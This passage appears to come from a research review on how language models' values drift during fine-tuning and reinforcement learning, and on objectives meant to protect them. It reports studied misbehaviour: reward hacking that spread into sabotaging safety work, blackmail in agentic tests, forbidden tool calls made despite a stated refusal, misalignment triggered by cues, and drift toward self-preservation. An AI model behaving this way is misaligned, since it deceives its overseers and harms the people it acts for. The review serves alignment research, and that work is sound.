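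$$\Delta u \gtrsim \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert F^{1/2}P\,\Delta\theta\right\rVert^2$$

The second condition is that g, the gradient of the task loss, starts out nearly at right angles to those directions, so Pg is close to zero. The third concerns how the gradient changes as training proceeds. If t is training time, following the gradient from θ* gives

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3)$$

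The first term is the initial direction of travel, which misses the sensitive directions. The second is the bend. The third condition is that the bend does not miss them:

$$\left\lVert F^{1/2}P\,(\nabla g)\,g\right\rVert \ge \gamma$$

for some γ above zero. If the first term contributes nothing, movement in the sensitive directions is then at least about γt²/2. Substituting that into the loss of safety gives

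$$\Delta u \gtrsim \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}$$

Doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16. If the gradient had pointed towards the sensitive directions from the start, the loss would have grown with t², so doubling the time would have multiplied it by four. The bend therefore causes almost no damage to safety at first, then damages it quickly, which could explain why refusals sometimes seem to collapse suddenly. The result holds only for short training times because it ignores higher powers of t.

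Interference alone doesn't explain how drift starts in a well-aligned model, because the safety gradient there is zero and so there is no first-order conflict. As the weights move in directions that safety is sensitive to, the safety gradient grows, and ordinary interference can then cause further drift.

Springer and colleagues tested the geometric explanation by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets. For each trained model, they compared a harmfulness score from 1 to 5 with an overlap score, which measures how far the model's weights had moved in the directions that matter for safe answers. The table gives the harmfulness scores for LLaMA.

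| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Conversation summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 random mathematics problems | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to break safety | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the overlap score separated the harmful datasets and the bad advice from the random harmless data. It didn't clearly pick out the Alpaca examples chosen to break safety, and with LoRA it had no clear relation to harmfulness. One proposed explanation is that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which make the original Fisher matrix a less reliable guide.

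The experiments support the claim that damage to safety is associated with movement in sensitive directions. They don't show that curvature caused the movement, because the researchers didn't compute the size of the curvature, which would take too much compute for models this large. The researchers also didn't check whether harm grows with the fourth power of time. They call the loss of safety inevitable when the three conditions hold, but the conditions evidently don't always hold, since training with LoRA on two harmless datasets left LLaMA's score at 1.10, slightly below its starting value.

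More direct evidence comes from a very small model. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* fine-tuned Pythia-70M, then trained it on pretraining data again and split each step's effect on the fine-tuning loss into first-order and second-order (curvature) parts. The second-order part mattered more when the fine-tuning had included less pretraining data. This shows that curvature affects how quickly later training undoes fine-tuning, but not that it affects how values change.

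Evidence from Guo and colleagues partly contradicts the idea that an aligned model sits on a sharp ridge. They found that safety depended on fewer directions than answering a science quiz did. The strongest direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for safety and 27% for the quiz. But safety training had reduced the curvature in these directions, about 100-fold in most layers. The curvature rose again only during fine-tuning on harmless data, increasing 11-fold in part of the last layer. High curvature may therefore result from this fine-tuning as well as cause the damage to safety.

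They also tested ASAM, a training method that searches for solutions where the loss is flat. For the Llama model with the most safety training, ASAM reduced attack success after training on 100 harmless examples from 59.6% to 42.1%, whereas LoRA reduced it to 11.0%. If sharpness were the main problem, a method that directly avoids it should probably have done better.

The curvature argument counts mainly against protections fixed before training, such as a precomputed projection, which can't adjust when the task gradient changes direction. Replay and KL anchoring on value prompts are less vulnerable because their gradients are recomputed at every step, so they begin to counteract changes in the model's answers to those prompts as soon as they occur. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* instead repairs safety after fine-tuning. It reports that fine-tuning preserves the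 shape of the loss on harmful content, which suggests that safe behaviour has been displaced rather than erased.

### A toy model of spillover

A model with two adjustable numbers, s and n, illustrates why the same objective can work well in one place and badly in another. Its output is s + n on prompts from the new task and s on unrelated prompts. Here s stands for whatever the task shares with the rest of the model's behaviour, such as a persona, and n for whatever is specific to the task. Both start at zero, and the target output on the task is 1.

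Plain training minimises (s + n − 1)². Both numbers receive the same gradient, so they rise together until each is 0.5. The model has then learned the task perfectly, but the increase in s has also changed its output on unrelated prompts by 0.5, even though raising n alone would have been enough to learn the task.

The effect of adding a squared penalty with a weight of 1 depends on what it covers. A penalty on the output for task prompts adds (s + n)² and moves the minimum to s + n = 0.5. A penalty on the output for unrelated prompts adds s², which is zero if n alone produces the task output. A penalty on both parameters adds s² + n². Replay adds (s − t)², where t is the replayed examples' target output for unrelated prompts.

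| Training | s (change on unrelated prompts) | n | s + n (task output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output penalty, task prompts | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Output penalty, unrelated prompts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty on both parameters | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Replay with target t | t | 1 − t | 1 |

The toy model reproduces much of the evidence. A penalty on the task's own prompts limits learning as much as it limits drift, while a penalty on other prompts can stop the drift without limiting learning. The choice of prompts is the main difference between Kaczér and colleagues' use of KL anchoring and Azarbal and colleagues'. Replay lets the model learn the whole task. It preserves the old behaviour if its target t is zero, as logit distillation does, but any other target teaches something new, as supervised replay did when it made Mistral refuse far more than before.

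It also shows why a broad change can be easier to learn than a narrow one. The solution s = n = 0.5, which uses the shared number, is a change of length 0.71, while s = 0, n = 1 has length 1. If trainers remove the penalty after the model has reached s = 0, n = 1, the task loss is already zero, so it doesn't move s. But any pressure towards small weights, such as weight decay, would start to raise s.

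Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove a more general result. For models trained with squared error, they give a lower bound on how much unrelated behaviour changes. The bound depends on how much the weight changes that alter the task output overlap with those that alter other outputs. In the toy model, the gradient of the task output is (1, 1) and the gradient of the unrelated output is (1, 0). Their dot product divided by the squared length of the task gradient is 1/2, which equals the spillover from plain training.

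In Kaczér and colleagues' 7B model, a penalty on task prompts reduced misaligned answers by 46% on the training topic but by about 91% on general questions. The toy model instead predicts that such a penalty reduces learning and drift by the same proportion. Part of the gap may arise because answers counted as misaligned only if they scored below a cut-off, so a modest shift in scores can move many answers across it.

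The toy model also has only one kind of unrelated prompt, so protecting one such prompt protects them all. Real models have many partly separate behaviours, which is why replaying thousands of general safety examples did not reliably protect privacy in Bakman and colleagues' experiments.

The figures in the table are also the values training eventually reaches, and real training often stops earlier. With the penalty on unrelated prompts, s rises to about 0.27 before falling back to zero, so this penalty would look much worse after a short run than after a long one. Finally, plain training moves s and n in a straight line, so the toy model can't show the bending that the curvature explanation depends on.

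### Matching explanations to objectives

Most tests of these objectives do little to distinguish between explanations, because nearly every explanation predicts that replaying good behaviour should help. The more informative tests concern details such as how much data the objective needs, which tokens it covers or which prompts it uses.

Refusals and broader values probably drift for partly different reasons. The first-few-tokens explanation fits how quickly refusals disappear and return, and the persona explanation fits emergent misalignment. Interference and curvature describe how the weights change, whichever behaviour is affected. Elasticity has the weakest support as a general cause, although the rebound that Ji and colleagues measured is real and still needs explaining.

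Each table entry gives the form of the objective that the explanation predicts will work best, followed by the result. "Held" means that experiments agree with the prediction, which doesn't prove the explanation. "Open" means that the experiments don't test the part of the prediction specific to that explanation. A dash means that the explanation makes no clear prediction.

| Explanation | Replay | KL anchoring | Representation regularisation | Self-consistency tasks | Identity-reinforcing tasks |
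|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient interference | Examples the model now gets wrong: held | On value prompts: held | – | Task answers in the model's own words: held | – |
| First few tokens | A few refusals: held | On the first tokens: mixed | At the end of the prompt: held | – | – |
| Elasticity | In large amounts: failed | – | – | – | Character built in during pretraining: mixed |
| General bad persona | On unrelated prompts: mixed | On unrelated prompts: held | Steering along the persona's direction: held | – | Strengthening the assistant: mixed |
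| Curvature | Throughout training: open | On value prompts, throughout training: open | With directions updated during training: open | – | – |

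## Whether these objectives work in reinforcement learning

Most of the experiments so far used supervised fine-tuning, but developers are rapidly increasing the compute they use for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning might change a model's values less, since training on a model's own answers tends to cause less forgetting. But in Seawell and colleagues' experiments, the reinforcement learning method GRPO cut the compassion score by at least half, so values can drift during reinforcement learning too.

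### What makes it a different test

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer can read the answers before training on them, but in reinforcement learning the model writes the answers during training, so a bad strategy can enter the training data even if every prompt is harmless. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, describes earlier work in which MacDiarmid and colleagues taught models about reward hacks, then trained them on tasks whose scoring they could cheat. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same point they began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work.

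A reward without loopholes might also change a model's character. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that rewarding outcomes strengthens whatever reasoning helps achieve them, and that such reasoning tends to favour self-preservation and acquiring resources, whatever the final goal. On this view, earlier training fixes some traits, such as honesty, less firmly than helpfulness, so they can drift more.

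Reinforcement learning runs can also be long, so a shift too small to notice after one update may be large after thousands.

### Traits that spread alongside the reward

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for how a trait spreads when the reward doesn't target it. Let s measure the trait in an answer, for example 1 if the answer considers an animal's welfare and 0 if it doesn't. Let T be the average of s over the model's answers, and let ω be the factor by which one update multiplies an answer's probability. For any trait that a reader can judge from the text alone, the change in T is

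$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to track a trait's average level in a population over generations. If the trait is measured from the model's activations, the equation needs a second term, because an update can change the score of the same text.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers consider the animals, and an update multiplies the probability of those answers by 0.9 on average and the probability of the others by 1.025. The share that consider the animals falls to 18%. This can happen even if the scorer doesn't penalize compassion itself. It might give higher scores to short answers, and the compassionate ones might be longer. If ten updates in a row each cut the share by a tenth, only about 7% of answers would still consider the animals.

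Soubki and colleagues tested the formula by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The formula closely matched the measured change over 100 updates.

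The researchers call this behaviour "sycophancy", which is perhaps a little unfair. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is much better than a guess, so a model that is weak at arithmetic gets more answers right by following it. Still, the model learned to rely on what it had been told even though the reward was accurate, and an unwanted trait can spread this way in practice.

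The formula is exact, but computing ω requires the updated model. The formula can therefore describe a change afterward but can't predict it. It suggests two ways for an added objective to protect a trait. The objective can reward the trait, so that answers showing it become more probable, or it can keep every ω close to 1, which slows the drift of all traits, good and bad.

### The KL penalty

KL anchoring mainly takes the second approach. In reinforcement learning, the usual method subtracts the penalty from the reward:

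$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}$$

where r is the task's reward, π_θ the model in training and π_θ₀ the reference model. Averaged over the model's own answers, the subtracted term is β times the KL divergence from the trained model to the reference model. If β is 0.1 and an answer has become 20 times as likely as it was, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3. A correct answer that earns a reward of 1 is still well worth giving.

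The penalty was standard in early work on training with human feedback, but it often didn't prevent drift. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues, who found that the penalty seemed to slow training without improving the trade-off between reward and drift. If so, stopping an unpenalised run early would give much the same model as adding a penalty and training for longer.

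Noukhovitch and colleagues showed the problem on a small scale. They trained one model to translate French into English and another to translate English into German, then used reinforcement learning to improve the whole chain from French to German. The reinforcement learning did not require the intermediate English to stay good. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one.

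| Method | French to German (the task) | French to English (the old skill) |
|---|---|---|
| First model frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| No protection | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Replay of the original training | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

The penalty recovered little of the lost English, while replay recovered most of it but lowered the task score by one point. The comparison is somewhat unfair to KL anchoring because the reference was a general model of English text rather than the original translator. The penalty could therefore discourage odd English but not fluent mistranslations of the French.

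Elastic Reset, which keeps a moving average of the model's weights during training, did best. It periodically replaces the model with this average and restarts the average from the original weights. The model loses a little task performance at each reset but relearns it quickly, and in this experiment the old skill did not decline as far again. On a second task, in which GPT-2 completed film reviews, Elastic Reset's advantage over ordinary training with a KL penalty was within the margin of error, and neither task tested whether the model kept its values.

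Recipes for training reasoning models differ on whether to keep the penalty. DeepSeek's recipe for R1, from early 2025, includes it. DAPO, an open recipe that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published a few months later, drops it on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. On long answers, the penalty can outweigh the reward. If each token of a 2,000-token answer becomes 1% more probable, the logarithms add up to about 20, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is about 2, twice the reward for a correct answer. Dropping the penalty may do little harm, since Chen and colleagues found that removing it usually made little difference to forgetting.

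### Rewarding good behaviour during training

The largest test of the other approach is the OpenAI study by Jagadeesh and colleagues. They replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture with conversations that reward good character, and compared the result with a baseline trained from the same starting point, with the same compute, on the ordinary mixture alone. The added conversations work like replay, except that the model writes its own answers and the reward scores them. This teaches good behaviour but doesn't train the model to reproduce its old answers.

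The researchers chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write realistic conversations that test each trait in 12 domains. In one conversation, a director wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes, which would mean changing the firmware while most of the robots are working. A good response is to look for a workaround first and, failing that, to update only a few robots that are charging, with a way to undo the change. Each conversation has its own marking criteria, so neither a blanket refusal nor simple obedience scores well.

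The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of alignment, safety and health advice, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. It was statistically significantly better on 30 evaluations and worse on three. On the 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, it beat the baseline on 14, but by an average of only 3.6 points, so the 9.1-point average may overstate the benefit in ordinary use.

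These results compare two finished models, so they show that the added data helped, but not how much of the gap between them came from preventing decline and how much from teaching the model something new.

Several further runs help to explain the gain:

- **Health only.** When all the added conversations were about health, the model still beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On coding tasks that could be passed only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.
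- **No health or science.** When the researchers left those subjects out, the model still improved on health and mental-health evaluations.
- **Generic rewards.** When they kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations. With the original rewards, it improved significantly on seven.

The last result is the most useful for designing an objective. Supervised replay trains the model on stored answers, but reinforcement learning trains it on a scorer's rewards, so adding the right prompts can achieve nothing if the scorer rewards the wrong thing.

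The trait-trained model also refused nearly twice as often as the baseline. Its refusal rate was 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5%. An increase of that size would be noticeable in a service with millions of users. But refusals don't account for the whole gain, because the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations in cases where neither model refused.

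Protecting the model's values didn't seem to stop it from learning. The trait-trained model matched or beat the baseline on every capability test, and it scored 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, compared with the baseline's 23.4%. This is a surprisingly large coding gain from replacing ordinary training with conversations about character. The reported error bars reflect variation between test questions, not between training runs, so luck could explain part of the coding gain and part of the alignment gain. The health-only run makes it unlikely that luck explains all of the alignment gain.

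In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and their own data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps of GRPO and reproduced the main results, including better scores on alignment benchmarks. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, or that the newer models had less room to improve.

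### Resistance to later pressure

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether prompts could undo the good behaviour. Prompting the models to give bad medical guidance lowered the baseline's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. Prompting them to give careful guidance helped both about equally. The training therefore made the model harder to prompt into harmful behaviour without making it unresponsive to prompts in general.

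They then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell, on scales where 1 is best.

| Evaluation | Model from before reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

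Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the trait-trained model's other behavior worsened much less. If the trait training caused the difference, it would protect strongly against emergent misalignment without requiring any control over the later training.

The comparison can't show that the added objective made the difference, because the other model had no reinforcement learning at all. As Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might entrench a model's behaviour just as well. The baseline from their other tests would be a suitable control, and fine-tuning it on the same bad advice would largely settle the question.

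They also warn that a method that makes a good character hard to change could do the same for a bad one that the developer failed to notice.

### Whether a better start keeps its lead

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic varied the model before reinforcement learning instead of adding to the reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model. The baseline had supervised training on general conversations and agentic tasks. The second version was first trained on documents about Claude's constitution, then had the same supervised training as the baseline. The third and fourth were also trained on the documents, but their supervised training consisted of high-quality answers, about avoiding harm for the third and about the model's own values for the fourth.

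All four models then went through reinforcement learning in environments that target harmlessness. The researchers tracked the models' willingness to blackmail or sabotage in fictional scenarios, their agreement with the constitution, and their results on a broader automated assessment. The baseline improved, but the models that started out better aligned stayed ahead of it throughout.

Only comparing the first two versions isolates the effect of the documents, since the others also differ in their supervised training. The larger limitation is that a lead that lasts through training on harmlessness might not last through months of training on code, which rewards passing tests. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.

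The same limitation weakens another of their conclusions. They rejected the idea that Claude 4's blackmail came from its capability training, partly because alignment kept improving during these runs. But the runs used only harmlessness environments, so they couldn't show how capability environments affect alignment.

Their supervised experiments give more detail on what makes a good starting point. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declines to misbehave only lowered its average rate of misbehaviour in three similar scenarios from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also included more reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set brought it to about 1%. They then matched that result with a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

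The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution as the last step in producing the advice, and without this step the rate was 19%. Anyone who tries the method with mediocre answers may wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

### Instilling values or guarding them

These results support instilling values well before reinforcement learning starts and worrying less about guarding them while it runs, an alternative to most of the methods in this report. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* develops this view. It focuses on the "pre-RL alignment checkpoint", the alignment-relevant properties a model already has when heavy reinforcement learning begins. One idea it illustrates is that this training has rich-get-richer dynamics.

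The Price equation shows why the starting point could matter so much. If a share p of answers shows some trait, and an update multiplies their probability by ω₁ on average and that of the others by ω₀, the equation becomes

$$\Delta T = p\,(1-p)\,(\omega_1 - \omega_0)$$

With a difference of 0.1 between the two factors, a strategy the model uses half the time gains 2.5 percentage points in one update, while one it uses once in a thousand answers gains only 0.01 points. If a model almost never cheats, there is therefore very little cheating for training to reinforce.

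But a slow start doesn't give lasting protection. If each update multiplies the odds of cheating by 1.1, a model that cheats once in a thousand answers will cheat half the time after about 72 updates. Making cheating a thousand times rarer at the start only doubles that to about 145 updates. Extreme rarity helps more if the model never tries the strategy during training. A run like Samyani and Jozdien's samples 51,200 answers, so a one-in-a-million strategy would have about a 5% chance of appearing even once. It would probably appear in a much longer run.

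The variety of the training also matters. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training made a model more likely to learn to reason about what earns reward, rather than simply learning behaviour that happens to earn it. Making this reasoning rarer at the start made the model less likely to learn it, but enough extra variety could always cancel the benefit.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo Research and others, 2026) examines more generally why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures behind these changes so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait as well as its symptoms. The researchers tested it on different training pipelines and models, and argue that such measurements give people a common way to test arguments that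 are now mostly qualitative.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that more varied safety training improves alignment. When they added tool descriptions and more complex system prompts to their harmlessness environments, the model's behaviour in the blackmail and sabotage scenarios improved faster, although the tools were never needed. This seems to conflict with the link between variety and reward-seeking, but the findings are compatible if variety favours whatever earns reward in every environment. That can be good behaviour in safety environments, but in a broad mixture of coding and mathematics tasks, the only thing rewarded everywhere may be satisfying the scorer.

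Jagadeesh and colleagues' main result is the best evidence against relying only on a good starting point. Their two models started from the same point but ended up an average of 9.1 points apart because of a difference in 5% of the training. Kutasov and colleagues held the reinforcement learning fixed and found that the starting point mattered. Neither study varied both the starting point and the reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear whether a well-prepared model would still benefit from trait data, or whether trait data could make up for poor preparation.

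## Whether protection holds in new contexts and after the objective is removed

Most of the results so far come from tests run right after training, often on prompts much like the ones used to protect the model. The values may hold only on such prompts, or they may weaken once training continues without the objective. These possibilities need separate tests, because a model could keep refusing harmful requests in chat through years of further training and still misbehave whenever it has tools, or it could behave well everywhere until a customer fine-tunes it.

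### Misalignment that returns with a cue

*Conditional misalignment* retested models that pass the usual test for emergent misalignment, adding small reminders of the bad training data to the same questions. It covered three protections: mixing benign examples into the bad data (a form of replay), training on benign examples afterwards, and wording the training prompts so that the bad answers seem acceptable, as inoculation prompting does. It did not test KL anchoring or preventive steering.

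Most of the experiments used insecure code as the bad data and everyday questions with answers from GPT-4.1 as the benign data. The cue was usually a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. For the model trained on requested insecure code, the cue was a note that the answer was for a class. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

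| Training | Model | Usual questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% benign | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% benign | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign examples | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.4 |
| Insecure code that the user requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1 |

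In the first rows, with a coding cue, 20% insecure code was easily enough to produce misalignment, and even 5% produced some. This weakens Betley and colleagues' finding that misalignment appeared only with at least 75% insecure code. The last row qualifies another of their findings, that insecure code does no broad harm when the user has asked for it. That finding still seems nearly true of GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the classroom cue.

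Benign training afterwards worked much better than mixing, but it took a lot of data. The remaining 0.4% would be easy to miss.

Another experiment made the benign data as similar to the bad data as possible. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which a fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions and did as well as the original on TruthfulQA. But it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked "How do I make a quick buck in the maritime industry?" and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The safe recipes had apparently taught it to confine its bad behaviour to fish and the sea. Within those topics the behaviour was still broad, since neither question was about recipes.

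Inoculation prompting had the least predictable triggers. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also gave misaligned answers under "You are a direct, honest assistant", which had no such effect on the original model. Another test used training data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models almost never said they were Hitler, while models trained without inoculation said so 31% of the time. With the inoculation prompt, the inoculated models said so nearly every time. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. Results varied widely between runs, and a differently worded inoculation prompt had far fewer triggers.

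In the self-consistency research, training on the model's own text reduced the problem in some models. Including written reasoning in the training data also helps. For DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the exact inoculation prompt was 18.4% in an earlier setup without reasoning and 3.1% when the training data included full reasoning.

Part of inoculation's apparent success may come from testing models without the prompt used in training. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* examines seven inoculation setups and finds that results are easy to misread when experimenters don't control for this change of context.

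### Why replay can leave the cue working

The toy model of spillover, with its shared number s and task-specific number n, helps explain these results. Suppose a new prompt resembles the task to a degree c between 0 and 1, so that the output on it is s + cn. The table shows how much each kind of training changes that output, using the values of s and n found earlier.

| Training | c = 0 (unrelated) | c = 0.5 | c = 1 (same as task) |
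|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Replay of the old behaviour on unrelated prompts | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output penalty on task prompts | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

In the toy model, replay removes all of the change on unrelated prompts, a third of it on prompts halfway to the task and none of it on the task itself. A test of unrelated questions therefore gives replay its most favorable result. The penalty on task prompts leaves less change near the task, but only because the model has learned half as much. Kaczér and colleagues' results on the training topic had roughly this pattern. If the toy model is right, KL anchoring on task text should also weaken the effect of cues, which would be worth testing.

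The toy model can't explain the Hitler result, in which the protected models did worse under the cue than unprotected ones. Inoculation prompting seems to tie the behaviour to the prompt more strongly than plain training ties it to anything.

All of these experiments put bad examples in the training data. They don't show whether a model whose refusals were protected during harmless training, such as on mathematics, would still refuse a harmful request worded like a mathematics problem.

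### From chat to agentic tasks

Giving a model tools changes its context far more than asking for a Python string does. The best-known example is *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models that learned to cheat. *Conditional misalignment* reports that MacDiarmid's team then gave such models ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, after which misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests.

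Something similar seems to have happened in a released model, Anthropic's Claude 4. Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all of its harmlessness training consisted of chat without tool calls. They now think this is largely why the model was willing to blackmail people in agentic scenarios.

A model can also refuse in words and still take the forbidden action in the same reply. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gave models the same prompts with and without tools. Violations rose substantially when tools were available, even for prompts that the models had refused in plain text, and some replies stated a refusal but also made a forbidden tool call. A judge that reads only the text would count those replies as safe.

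Many agentic risks don't involve a harmful request. A user whose disk is nearly full might ask an assistant to delete as much as possible, and a careful assistant would check which files matter first. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested 19 open models on 144 tasks of this kind with simulated tools. All 19 scored poorly on safety, usually because they acted at the first opportunity without finding out more. A replay buffer of refusals could hardly prevent that, since refusing isn't the right response.

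Refusals can also fail after a much smaller change. Minder and colleagues trained their models with a special marker at the start of the assistant's turn, then replaced it with the ordinary word "assistant" during testing. Refusals broke down in every model, and the models given a character during pretraining lost the most. Scores for following the constitution and avoiding risky choices barely changed. Those scores come from multiple-choice questions, so they don't measure how the models would act, but they are further evidence that refusals and other values can fail separately.

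### Covering more contexts

Replay examples should vary in context as well as subject. If a customer's data consists of code templates, the buffer should include questions about honesty and harm that ask for answers in a code template. The customer's data already contains the likely cues, so a provider could generate such examples automatically by rewriting its usual value prompts in the customer's format and on the customer's topics. These examples needn't conflict with the task, since a company can train a model on fishing reports and still replay good answers to ethical questions about fishing.

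Added training data can also protect a model's values in contexts the data doesn't match. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, greatly reduced misbehaviour in agentic scenarios with chat-only advice data. It would be unwise to count on the same generalisation for refusals and emergent misalignment, where the effects of added examples have often stayed local.

An evaluation is also less informative when its scenarios resemble the training data. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic scenarios similar to its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Any auxiliary objective whose prompts overlap with the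 test carries the same risk.

### When the objective stops

Du and colleagues' tests of ProCon and Yanagisawa and colleagues' tests of a KL penalty provide some evidence that a penalty can protect a model even if it is applied only early in training. In both cases, though, training continued on the same data, so the model had already learned much of the task by the time the penalty ended.

The toy model shows why a new task is a harder test. Suppose protected training has reached s = 0 and n = 1, and the model is then trained on a second task with its own specific number m, which starts at zero. The output on this task is s + m, and the target is again 1. Plain training raises s and m together until each is 0.5, so the model's behaviour on unrelated prompts changes as much as it would have during the first task without protection.

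If an objective only directs what the model learns from one dataset, there is therefore no reason to expect it to help with the next. To last, protection has to change something that later training acts on, such as how easily s moves. Pretraining on good behaviour, training a character and strengthening the model's identity are all attempts at this. Elasticity and weight decay could also cause drift to resume even when no new task requires it.

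### Documents about well-behaved AIs

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried to build durable values by changing the text a model is trained on before it becomes an assistant. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. For one model, about 1% of the text was synthetic stories, articles and lectures in which AIs face a tempting bad option and choose a better one. They asked both models thousands of two-option questions about deception, power-seeking and similar risks. The model trained without the synthetic documents chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the model trained with them did so 9% of the time. On questions from a textbook that wasn't used to create the documents, the rates were 40% and 6%.

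The difference lasted through standard post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model was still misaligned 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the other model.

An apparent case of elasticity in a realistic setting disappeared in a larger test. An early online draft of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that about 120 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python made the models return to the tendencies they had before post-training. The ordinary model lost what post-training had added, while the model trained on good examples became more aligned. When the researchers repeated the test with about six times as much data and a slightly different mix, the models no longer reverted, and the researchers added a note saying that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves".

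In the newer test, all the models roughly kept the misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training. Tice and colleagues conclude that the benefits of their method are robust to harmless training. The benefits did persist, but the less aligned models also kept their tendencies. The training evidently did little to change these answers, so the test can't show whether the good values were unusually durable. The training also reused multiple-choice questions that the models had seen before, and the alignment test is also multiple choice.

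The advantage was of little use under harsher training. All the models showed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and no version consistently did better than the others. Good behaviour learned from documents therefore does not necessarily resist change. Jagadeesh and colleagues' trait-trained model did seem to resist similar training, but the test lacked a matched control.

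### The same documents in a reasoning model

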